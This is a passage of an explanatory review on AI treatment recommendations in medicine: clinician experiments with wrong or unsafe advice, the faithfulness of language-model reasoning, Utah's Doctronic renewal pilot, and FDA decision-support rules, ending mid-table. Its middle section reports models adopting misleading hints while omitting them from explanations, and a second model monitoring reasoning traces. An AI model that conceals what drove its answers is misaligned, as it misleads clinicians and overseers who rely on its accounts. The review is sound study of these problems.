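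Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar. But more familiar clinicians tended to score lower and be more confident.

The scores measure agreement with five experts, all from the northeastern United States, not whether patients improved. Psychiatrists often have several defensible choices, so some low scores may reflect differences of opinion. This matters less for the wrong recommendations, because the experts had rated those drugs as poor choices.

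The clinicians saw each recommendation with one of four kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Score with correct advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo: a statement that the advice used the patient's diagnostic codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features: four facts from the patient's history that influenced the prediction | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb: for example, prefer a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia | 0.390 | 0.327 |

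In an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, wrong advice did the most harm when it came with a list of features. This was the only kind of explanation with which clinicians did significantly worse than they had without any advice. But they did not do significantly worse with the list than with wrong advice that had no explanation, so it is unclear whether the list made wrong advice more persuasive.

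### Doses from a real program

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis. The 24 cases came from the Boston hospital records, and the advice came from the AI Clinician, the sepsis program that several members of the team had helped develop. Each doctor saw some patients with no advice, some with the range of doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, some with the program's dose, and some with the program's dose and an explanation.

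The researchers measured how far the doses differed from those that doctors chose for the same patients without advice:

| Information shown | Difference in fluid (ml per hour) | Difference in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| Program's dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| Program's dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The program's advice had a statistically significant influence on the doses doctors chose for both drugs, with or without an explanation. Other doctors' doses had no statistically significant influence. The team counted differences in either direction, so ordinary disagreement between doctors accounts for part of the differences. Adding an explanation made almost no difference to the program's influence, and doctors who said they found the explanations useful were no more likely to follow the advice.

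The explanation only listed the five measurements that made the patient most typical of the state the program had assigned them to, and gave no reason for the dose itself. Several doctors said the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible.

In the experiment, doctors changed their prescriptions on the advice of a program that no randomised trial had tested. Nobody knows the right dose for these patients, so the experiment can't show whether the changes made the prescriptions better or worse.

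### Unsafe advice at the bedside

The same group then tested advice that most specialists would consider dangerous (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). They put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses before and after seeing advice on a screen. The researchers had made up the advice, which was unsafe for two of the six patients. For instance, it recommended a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure.

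The researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%). The figure rises to 92% if it includes doctors who did not stop the dose but asked for a senior or second opinion. The paper's abstract gives 92% as the share who rejected unsafe advice, which is generous because the colleague might have agreed with the machine.

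This result is much better than the mammogram experiment's, but 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead unless a colleague intervened. The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe ones. On a real ward, unsafe advice would presumably be rarer. If 10 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors stopped advice at the same rates, they would stop 8 unsafe recommendations, miss 2, and also stop 287 safe ones. If the model was better than the doctors, patients would lose much of its benefit because of this caution.

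Asking whether a doctor would stop a dose also misses subtler effects, because a doctor can reject an extreme dose and still prescribe more than before. On average, doctors changed their vasopressor dose by 0.08 micrograms per kg per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe doses were much further from normal practice, so moving even part of the way towards them meant a larger change.

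With each doctor, the nurse also followed a script to argue for one of the two unsafe recommendations. Two junior doctors who had decided to stop the dose changed their minds. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), which could protect patients if someone is available to give one.

The team had to define "unsafe" by what specialists would find unacceptable, because there is no agreed correct dose. Extreme overdoses are easy to recognise by that standard. But the AI Clinician is supposed to improve on normal practice, so it will sometimes recommend a dose that most doctors wouldn't choose. Festor and colleagues call this a "mysterious oracle dilemma". When unusual advice comes without a good explanation, a doctor has to judge it by how far it is from the usual dose, which doesn't show whether it is a mistake or an improvement.

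### Doctors who trusted a dipstick more than an AI

Doctors can also give an AI too little weight. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, surveyed 372 primary care doctors in Denmark about invented patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. The doctors estimated the chance of infection before and after seeing one new piece of information. Half of them saw the result of a urine dipstick test. The others saw a prediction from an imaginary AI that used the patient's medical history and dipstick result. The researchers described the two as equally accurate, with each positive in 80% of patients with an infection and negative in 60% of those without one.

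The doctors should therefore have changed their estimates equally in both groups, but those who received AI results changed theirs by 41% less than those who received dipstick results. About a third of the AI group mostly ignored the results, compared with 7% of the dipstick group.

The problem was mainly with negative results. Suppose a doctor starts out thinking that there is a 50% chance of infection. The average behaviour that Huang and colleagues measured would lead to these new estimates:

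| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 67% | 25% |
| Doctors shown the dipstick | 68% | 23% |
| Doctors shown the AI | 65% | 35% |

A negative result is more informative than a positive one here, because the test misses only a fifth of infections but gives many false alarms. The doctors accounted for this almost perfectly with the dipstick, which medical schools teach them to use for ruling out infection. With the AI, they treated positive and negative results as equally informative, although they had been given the same accuracy figures.

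Among doctors who had planned to prescribe an antibiotic, 40% changed their minds after a negative dipstick, but only about 25% did so after a negative AI result. The AI did not compare treatments, but doctors would have prescribed more unnecessary antibiotics because they gave its negative results too little weight.

In a later part of the survey, the doctors saw both results together. Some learned that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added nothing new. These doctors changed their estimates as much as those who believed the two results were independent. In similar cases, prescribing rose from about 9% to 17% when a positive dipstick appeared beside a positive AI result that already included it. This comparison rests on only 130 responses, but it suggests that doctors who are shown a model's inputs may count the same evidence twice.

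### When doctors rely on the machine

The Danish doctors' scepticism seems to contradict the trust that Vinas and colleagues found. Familiarity with the task may partly explain the difference, since Danish primary care doctors often see urinary infections, while nobody had experience of the invented disease. Other experiments fit this pattern. Nagendran and colleagues cite one in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study mainly of nurses, reports that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. It contrasts this with an earlier study in which 223 dermatologists relied mostly on their own judgement.

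The tasks differed in other ways too, and experience did not always matter. In the sepsis experiment, doctors with more years of practice stayed about as close to the program's doses as their junior colleagues. But if clinicians do rely most on a machine when they know least, their power to reject its advice will protect patients least in the decisions where a black box could help most. For example, a specialist can recognise a dangerous vasopressor dose but not a wrong result from Artera's prostate test.

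### Whether explanations help

The treatment experiments give little support for many developers' hope that an explanation will reveal the flaw in bad advice. In the antidepressant study, clinicians scored highest with a list of the relevant features when the advice was correct, and lowest with such a list when it was wrong. These differences could be due to chance, but they would also be expected if explanations made clinicians follow advice more often without helping them judge it. Nagendran and colleagues describe an experiment outside medicine in which both good and poor explanations made advice more influential. In their own study, however, the explanation did not increase the program's influence.

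Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed where 19 of the 38 doctors in the simulated ward had looked, to see whether doctors use explanations to catch errors (*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*). The screen showed four explanations around the recommended dose, including the most important measurements and the predicted change in the patient's risk of death. The doctors' eyes rested on the screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Most of the extra attention went to the recommended dose. Each explanation received an average of 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance.

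The team concluded that the explanations had not clearly kept doctors from following bad advice. But the study was too small to rule out a real difference in attention. The explanations were also identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so a doctor who studied them closely might have found nothing wrong with them. A fairer test would pair unsafe advice with the explanation a faulty model would produce.

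Results from diagnostic studies are more mixed. Nagendran and colleagues cite one in which explanations helped non-radiologist doctors read chest X-rays more accurately. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised experiment in which a biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and explanations did not fully correct the problem.

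The studies differ partly in what the explanation lets a doctor check. A doctor can look for disease in a marked area of an X-ray, but a list of measurements doesn't show whether a dose will help. The rules of thumb in the antidepressant experiment came closer to being useful, because a psychiatrist can ask whether a patient with insomnia needs a sedating drug. When the advice was wrong, clinicians did slightly better with the rules than with the other explanations, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. None of these treatment experiments tested fluent explanations written by a language model.

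### From invented patients to real wards

Most of these experiments used short written cases, often called vignettes, which let researchers show many doctors the same patient and change only the advice. Doing this with a real patient would be unethical if the advice was dangerous. But the doctors could not examine the patient, consult the family or wait an hour to see whether a small dose worked. That information might help them catch more mistakes in practice, though they might catch fewer on a busy night, when following the advice saves time.

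Vinas and colleagues used an invented disease in their experiments, so no doctor could already know the answer. But doctors also lacked the knowledge they normally use to question a recommendation. A psychiatrist told by an AI that lithium is useless for mania, for example, would object immediately. The results therefore apply better to new treatments and unfamiliar groups of patients than to routine care.

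Wrong advice was unusually common in the antidepressant study, where a third of the recommendations were wrong, and in the simulated ward, where a third were unsafe. This gave doctors plenty of reason to stay alert, and they might check less carefully after months of good advice from a real system. The mammogram experiment suggests that trust can build after only ten correct suggestions, although the researchers did not test whether a different start would have changed the results.

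Longer experience could also make sceptical doctors more willing to use a good model. Huang and colleagues note that their doctors encountered the AI only once, and cite early evidence that radiologists who received feedback over time rejected AI advice less often. Feedback works best when it is quick and clear, but the doctors who learned at once whether each invented patient had recovered still failed to notice that the labels were false.

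Real treatments rarely give such clear results. With Artera's prostate test, a doctor would have to wait years to see whether men who tested negative did as well without hormone therapy. The trial figures suggest that about four of 60 such men treated with radiotherapy alone would develop metastases within 15 years. If hormone therapy worked as well for them as for the average man in the trial, giving it to all 60 would cut that to about three.

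## Language models that give reasons with their treatment advice

The clinicians in those experiments saw short, fixed explanations, such as a list of measurements. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can write a fluent argument for almost any recommendation and tailor it to the particular patient. A doctor who asks why it chose a drug will therefore nearly always get an answer, but the answer may not describe what led the model to that drug.

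### How a model produces a drug and a reason

A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. When a doctor types in a case, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product with one term for each token:

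P(y | x) = Π P(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

Here x is the doctor's text and yⱼ is the jth token of the answer. The answer y includes both the drug and the reason for it. The model produces both with the same calculation, which does not require the reason to describe how the model arrived at the drug.

If a model names a drug before giving its reason, the stated reason is a post hoc explanation and can't have influenced the choice. Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the trace can influence the answer. But the model may have been likely to recommend one drug from the start, and the trace may then only supply arguments for it.

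A language model can learn to give reasons from arguments written to justify a treatment that was already chosen. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted *RES-MR*, their model for recommending drugs, to give reasons that doctors could check. They gave GPT-5 each patient's diagnoses and notes, related facts from a medical database, and the drugs that the patient's doctors had prescribed. GPT-5 then wrote a step-by-step argument leading to those drugs. The team used these arguments to train a second model, which writes an argument and then a prescription without seeing what the doctors prescribed. If a doctor had prescribed the wrong drug, GPT-5 would presumably have written an argument for it too.

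Written reasons can still be useful. Suppose a model recommends a beta-blocker, which can be dangerous in asthma, and writes that the patient has no lung disease. A doctor who knows about the patient's asthma will catch the mistake. The model might also cite a randomised trial of the drug, which the doctor can look up. The trial is good evidence even if it did not influence the model's choice.

### Testing whether the stated reason is the real one

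Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model can give a correct answer and a complete argument even though the argument did not cause the answer. To detect this, researchers have to change something and see what happens, because reading the argument more carefully won't reveal it.

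*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) changed facts in medical exam questions. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and a small model correctly chose acetazolamide. The researchers then replaced "acute" with "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different illness that develops over years at high altitude, but the model's reasoning still discussed the acute illness, and its answer stayed the same.

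Across the 11 models whose reasoning the team could read, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer. Keeping the answer was usually defensible, since two doctors who reviewed 197 edited questions judged the original answer still acceptable in 98.5% of them. The worry is that the reasoning so often didn't mention the change. Some of the edits altered only a patient's age or sex, though, and a doctor might not mention those either if they made no difference. The models were also small, and one trained specifically to reason did better, with 51% of edits changing neither its reasoning nor its answer.

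Another test removes a fact the model gave as a reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models 150 exam questions and had them name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer.

A model may have relied on a fact even if deleting that fact leaves its answer unchanged. A stiff neck is a real reason to diagnose meningitis, for example, but if the patient also has a fever and bacteria in the spinal fluid, deleting the stiff neck should not change the diagnosis. Bolla and colleagues found that deletions changed correct answers less often than incorrect ones (21% against 40%), and suggest that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that easy questions contain plenty of evidence for the right answer, whereas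 a model that is close to guessing may change its answer after any small edit. Their data fit this explanation, because the more consistently a model answered a question, the less difference the deletions made.

Adding a misleading hint gives clearer results, because the researchers know what they added. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 100 exam questions with a hint that a certain wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, and the other two almost never did.

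### A larger test with misleading medical information

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, ran a much larger version of this test with 8,627 questions. They added one misleading sentence to each question. In one version, the sentence was a made-up clinical claim that supported a wrong answer, and in another, it said only that the wrong answer was correct. They tested a small DeepSeek model, OpenAI's larger open model gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI's commercial GPT-5.4. For a subset of 1,153 questions, they also checked what the models disclosed.

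| | DeepSeek (small) | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong answer after a made-up claim | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong answer after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Response mentioned the made-up claim | 90% | 46% | 48% |
| Response mentioned the bare assertion | 27% | 7% | 13% |

The bare assertion misled the models more often, and their responses mentioned it less. In the subset, 87% of GPT-5.4's responses to the assertion did not mention it, and 61% of those gave the wrong answer it suggested. So about 53% of all its responses to the assertion in the subset would have given a reader a wrong answer with no sign of where it came from.

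The assertion made GPT-5.4 choose the suggested answer 71 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from an authority, but only 4 points more often when it seemed to come from the patient. This is a concern in hospitals, where a mistaken diagnosis can pass from one note to the next until it looks like an established fact.

The reasoning traces mentioned the misleading sentence 81% to 98% of the time, much more often than the final responses did. But the companies behind the leading commercial models do not release full traces, so doctors usually can't read them.

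Linzmayer and Elhadad also examined 40 traces in which the DeepSeek model reached the wrong answer without mentioning the added sentence. They cut each trace off at various points, attached the first part to the question without the misleading sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. If the model still reached the wrong answer, the influence must have been in the reasoning itself. When the added sentence was a made-up claim, the model began reaching the wrong answer at least half the time about a third of the way through the typical trace. When it was a bare assertion, this happened about 70% of the way through. Even a full trace can therefore contain arguments that favour a wrong answer without showing why they do.

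A second language model could catch some of these errors. When it read an open model's trace and had guidance on what to look for, it flagged 78% of the corrupted decisions and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. It caught at most 32% when it read only the final responses. If 100 of every 10,000 recommendations were corrupted, the second model would catch 78 of them using the traces but also flag 495 sound ones, so a doctor would find a real problem in only about one in seven flagged cases.

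These were exam questions with one correct answer, and accepting an authority's word is sometimes reasonable. The results show that when something misleads a model, its explanation often leaves out the reason for its answer, but they don't show how often hospital records mislead models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations generally help to predict their behaviour. Only about 7% of leading models' explanations led every predictor to the wrong conclusion, compared with about 15% for small models. But written reasoning may become less useful for checking models, because OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models become better at reasoning without writing it down as their initial training improves.

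### A convincing explanation of a wrong diagnosis

A study led by Orson Xu at Columbia University, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, tested how such explanations affect their readers. Columbia DBMI describes the study in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions from images with the help of an AI. Some saw only the AI's diagnosis, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model.

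Explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% without one. By these figures, an AI that explained itself would have to be right more than about 61% of the time for lay people's accuracy to improve overall. The explanations also often made them more confident in wrong answers.

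The AI improved experienced physicians' overall accuracy by 25.8% without explanations and 17.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations did help the physicians judge when to be confident. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy stayed about the same, but medical students accepted the wrong advice more readily.

Physicians were more likely to accept the AI's answer if they saw it before forming their own opinion, especially when it came with an explanation. This is a form of automation bias, and hospitals could reduce it by asking physicians to record their own view first.

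The task was diagnosis, so the physicians could check the explanation against the image and similar cases they had seen. They would have much less to check against if a model explained why one antidepressant would suit a patient better than another. The study is therefore weak evidence that experience would protect doctors from a persuasive argument for the wrong treatment.

### Tests that ask what to do for the patient

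Much of this research relies mostly on exam questions about diagnosis, but some benchmarks, or standard tests, cover treatment decisions. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) tested eight models on questions about whether someone could safely take more of an over-the-counter medicine. Some cases were ambiguous, and a good answer had to recognise that.

Giving the models a checklist made all eight better at recognising ambiguous cases, but four became less accurate overall. With the checklist, GPT-5.4-mini identified 95.2% of the ambiguous cases but got only 30.9% of all the questions right, less than the 32.2% it would have scored by always answering yes. Giving the models facts about the drug made all eight more accurate, but six became worse at recognising ambiguity. A hospital could therefore change a model's advice considerably by changing its instructions, and a model that seems careful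 may just rarely give definite answers.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared the treatment choices of models and clinicians when researchers changed the patient's gender or the writing style of the case description. The clinicians' choices were more stable. Average treatment rates did not reveal the models' instability. For example, a model could recommend treatment for 50 of 100 patients both before and after a change of style, yet reverse its advice for 20 of the 100. Each version of the advice might come with a plausible reason, so a doctor who saw only one would not know that a different writing style would have reversed it.

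Neither benchmark measured whether patients did better when treated on a model's advice. The answer to a dosing question usually follows from the drug's label, but choosing between two suitable drugs depends on how differently they would affect the individual patient, which no label gives.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI, a chatbot from the company Doctronic, take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). Renewing a prescription is a treatment decision, though a narrow one, because someone has to judge whether the patient should keep taking the drug.

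The chatbot can renew a prescription from a licensed provider for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Its list of about 190 drugs excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The monitoring rule should exclude lithium. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the list includes other psychiatric drugs and birth control.

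The pilot has three phases. In Phase 1, a licensed clinician must approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The system checks patients' identities and prescriptions and refers uncertain cases to a physician.

To make this possible, Utah agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

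### What the chatbot cannot see

The chatbot relies on what patients tell it and on Surescripts, a record of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. It does not normally have patients' full medical records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information this leaves out, such as falling kidney function, low blood pressure or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a critic who points out that the chatbot, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

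Even a faithful explanation may not show whether a treatment is safe. A chatbot might truthfully report that it renewed a patient's lisinopril because the patient had taken it for two years and felt well, but the patient's kidneys could still be failing.

The office argued that ordinary care is often no better informed. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without a doctor's permission. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for people they have never met, and busy clinics approve requests with little review. The office also cited an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medication as prescribed, so delays in renewal can do harm too.

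The comparisons are fair, but the office admitted that they are incomplete. A pharmacist can talk to the patient in person, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Past test results matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

The office considered requiring Doctronic either to obtain each patient's records or to arrange a video appointment. It decided against this because many people have no regular doctor, including about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. It also argued that the list already excludes the drugs for which records matter most. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic offer both options and record why patients decline. But the original list evidently included some drugs that need close monitoring. The same memorandum calls for current laboratory results before the chatbot renews the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and for a blood test with the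 diuretic chlorthalidone. It also recommends removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list.

### Agreement with doctors

Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). TechTarget reports that in the state's five-month results, the clinicians who reviewed the chatbot's recommendations agreed with most of them.

High agreement is easy to achieve when most requests are routine. Suppose that 1,000 patients ask for renewals and 30 of them should not get one. A program that approved every request would agree with a careful doctor 97% of the time but wrongly approve all 30. The more useful figure is how many of those 30 requests the chatbot would stop. Because the clinicians in the pilot see the AI's recommendation before they judge a request, they may agree with it more often than if they had decided first, as physicians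 did in the Columbia study.

About three months into the pilot, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from disagreements between its system and clinicians as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them in later phases. Clinicians were still approving every renewal, so these results are weak evidence of how safe the chatbot would be without that check.

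The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. By July the board wanted the state to halt the pilot, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*. The pilot was still running in its seventh month, and its original 12-month term will end in January 2027 unless the state extends it. Utah has also signed an agreement with a second company, Legion Health.

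### Who answers for the decision

Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wanted the malpractice clause removed and the limit lifted for renewal decisions, arguing that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement.

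Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard argue that this responsibility should stay with doctors. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but they think treatment is different because it involves deciding which risks a particular patient should accept. Patients often differ from the people in trials, or want something other than what the trials measured. A doctor may have good reason to depart from the standard answer in such cases, and someone must be accountable for that choice.

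Parsons and Rodman add that doctors are accountable only if they still reason about the decision and have a stake in the outcome. A doctor who approves hundreds of renewals at a glance would not meet this standard, even after signing each one. They also believe that people who must answer for a result weigh the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. That is probably true, but it does not always help the patient, since a doctor who fears blame may order unnecessary tests or avoid a risk worth taking.

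The investor Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel take the opposing view in a *JAMA* article. They argue that AI already outperforms physicians at diagnosing, prescribing and managing chronic disease, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. They expect the gap to widen as the technology improves and doctors lose skills by relying on it. If they are right, a doctor who overrules the AI will usually make the decision worse, and keeping doctors involved could harm patients.

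Some of the experiments on wrong advice support that last step. Clinicians in the antidepressant study would have scored higher by always accepting the top recommendation, and doctors in the simulated intensive care ward rejected some safe doses. But the researchers chose how often the advice was wrong and used specialists' opinions to define the right answer. Showing that AI prescribes better than doctors requires evidence that patients do better, which strong results in diagnosis can't provide.

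Few practising doctors agree with the *JAMA* article. In a survey by Sermo, a network for physicians, 99% said doctors should have the final say over AI recommendations, and none wanted AI to manage routine decisions without oversight. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, replied that medicine also requires human judgement and intuition. Doctors have a stake in this question, as do people who invest in or run health technology companies. Many physicians nevertheless already use AI to help choose treatments. In a survey by the association, 30% of those who used AI said it helped them create treatment plans, while 17% used it to assist with diagnoses.

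Researchers could settle part of the dispute with a trial that randomly assigns patients renewing prescriptions to the AI alone, a doctor alone, or a doctor who decides first and then sees the AI's advice. They could compare hospital admissions and how many patients kept taking the drugs they needed. Even if the AI alone did best, someone would still have to answer for the patients it harmed. Under Utah's proposed terms, that could be the company, which would have money at stake even though nobody there had met the patient. Holding the company liable may be enough for renewing a blood pressure tablet. It seems less adequate for a man deciding whether to have hormone therapy, because the right choice depends partly on how much he would mind the side effects.

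## Laws that ask whether a doctor can check the basis of a recommendation

In the United States, software that recommends treatments can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if doctors can check the basis for its recommendations. The European Union regulates most such software whether or not doctors can check that basis, and will require developers to help hospitals interpret the output. Neither bans models whose recommendations can't be explained or gives most patients a clear right to learn why a model recommended their treatment.

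### The American exemption

The FDA has long regulated software that helps doctors diagnose or treat disease. Congress exempted some of it in 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the conditions, and a program must meet all four:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
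2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support health professionals, or give them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose includes letting those professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

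One of the FDA's examples is a warning that a patient with asthma should not take certain beta-blockers. A doctor can easily check the warning against the patient's history and the drug's label.

Developers can still sell software that doesn't meet one of the conditions, but it counts as a device, and they may need the FDA's authorisation first. The agency then examines the evidence itself, as it did with Artera's prostate software. The exemption in effect lets a doctor's review replace the regulator's. It covers only software for health professionals, so a program that gives recommendations directly to patients is a device.

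### What the FDA changed in 2026

The FDA publishes guidance on how it interprets the four conditions. The guidance is not legally binding, but developers can use it to see when the agency expects to regulate them. The FDA replaced the 2022 version on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new one with a small correction on 29 January.

In the 2022 version of its guidance, which Innolitics (2022) transcribed under the title *2017 FDA Guidance*, the FDA counted software as a device if it named a single treatment, reasoning that such software directs doctors instead of supporting them. It also warned of automation bias, since people may be more likely to accept a single answer without thinking than to accept the first item on a list that way. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added limits not in the Act, according to Covington's *5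 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

The four conditions are still the same, but the FDA now applies them differently:

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Software that names one option | A device | Still a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions |
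| Software that gives a risk score | A device | The same leniency for some scores, such as the future risk of heart disease, but not the risk in the next 24 hours |
| Software for urgent decisions | A device, because it does more than support the doctor | Still a device, mainly because the doctor has no time to review the basis |
| Patient information the software can use | Information that doctors normally discuss and whose relevance to the decision they accept | Also less commonly discussed information, if accepted sources support its relevance to patient care |
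| Description of the method | A plain-language account of the algorithm, its data and its testing | Much the same, but a summary suited to the user is enough |

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA has chosen not to regulate some software that names one option, but has not accepted that such software meets the conditions, and could change its mind. They add that the agency did not ask for public comments, which is unusual for changes this large. They are lawyers who invite software companies to consult them, and they welcome the lighter disclosure. Even so, they question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patients' safety.

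Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". Suppose guidelines allow five drugs for a patient and a model predicts that one of them will work best. If the other four are still appropriate, the FDA would regulate the model as a device. If the prediction makes them inappropriate, almost any model that predicts the best drug could avoid regulation. The FDA's examples suggest a lenient reading. They include software that recommends one specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, although doctors can often choose between several.

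Offering a list of treatments may also protect doctors less than the FDA assumed in 2022. Clinicians in the antidepressant experiment saw five drugs but still made worse choices when a poor one was at the top.

### What counts as a reviewable basis

To make the basis reviewable, the FDA recommends that developers tell doctors:

- what the program is for and which patients it suits
- which inputs it needs and why they are relevant
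- how it works in general, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies
- anything important about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data

This applies to complex and proprietary programs too. The FDA includes machine learning among the methods a developer might describe, so a program that uses it can still be exempt.

Two of the FDA's examples are programs that rank drugs using a database of clinical studies. One ranks chemotherapy drugs and is exempt. It gives the doctor the full study reports, summarises how strong each study is, and identifies the studies whose patients were most like the doctor's own. The other ranks treatments for depression. It is a device because it does not supply the full reports or identify the closest studies. In both examples, the doctor needs evidence that the treatments work.

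The FDA also wants some explanation of the model. Another example is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that recommends follow-up after a mammogram. It counts as a device partly because it does not tell doctors which variables most influenced its recommendations. Its developer also does not properly disclose the inputs or show that the test data were independent of the training data. The FDA does not ask for a mechanistic explanation in any of these examples.

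The law also does not require a randomised trial. A developer could truthfully tell doctors that a program learned from hospital records and predicted well for held-out patients. Each doctor would then have to judge whether confounding by indication had distorted the program's advice. Specialists disagreed in print about whether it had distorted the advice of the AI Clinician, the sepsis program, so a busy doctor has little chance of settling such a question.

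### A readable formula and a neural network

Suppose one company sells a formula for choosing diabetes drugs, much like the model that Dennis and colleagues built. It uses nine routine measurements, ranks five drugs and shows how each measurement affects the ranking. A second company sells a neural network that uses the same measurements, names one drug and gives no other information.

| Condition | Formula | Neural network |
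|---|---|---|
| No images, patterns or signals | Meets it, because it uses separate test results | Meets it for the same reason |
| Uses medical information | Meets it | Meets it |
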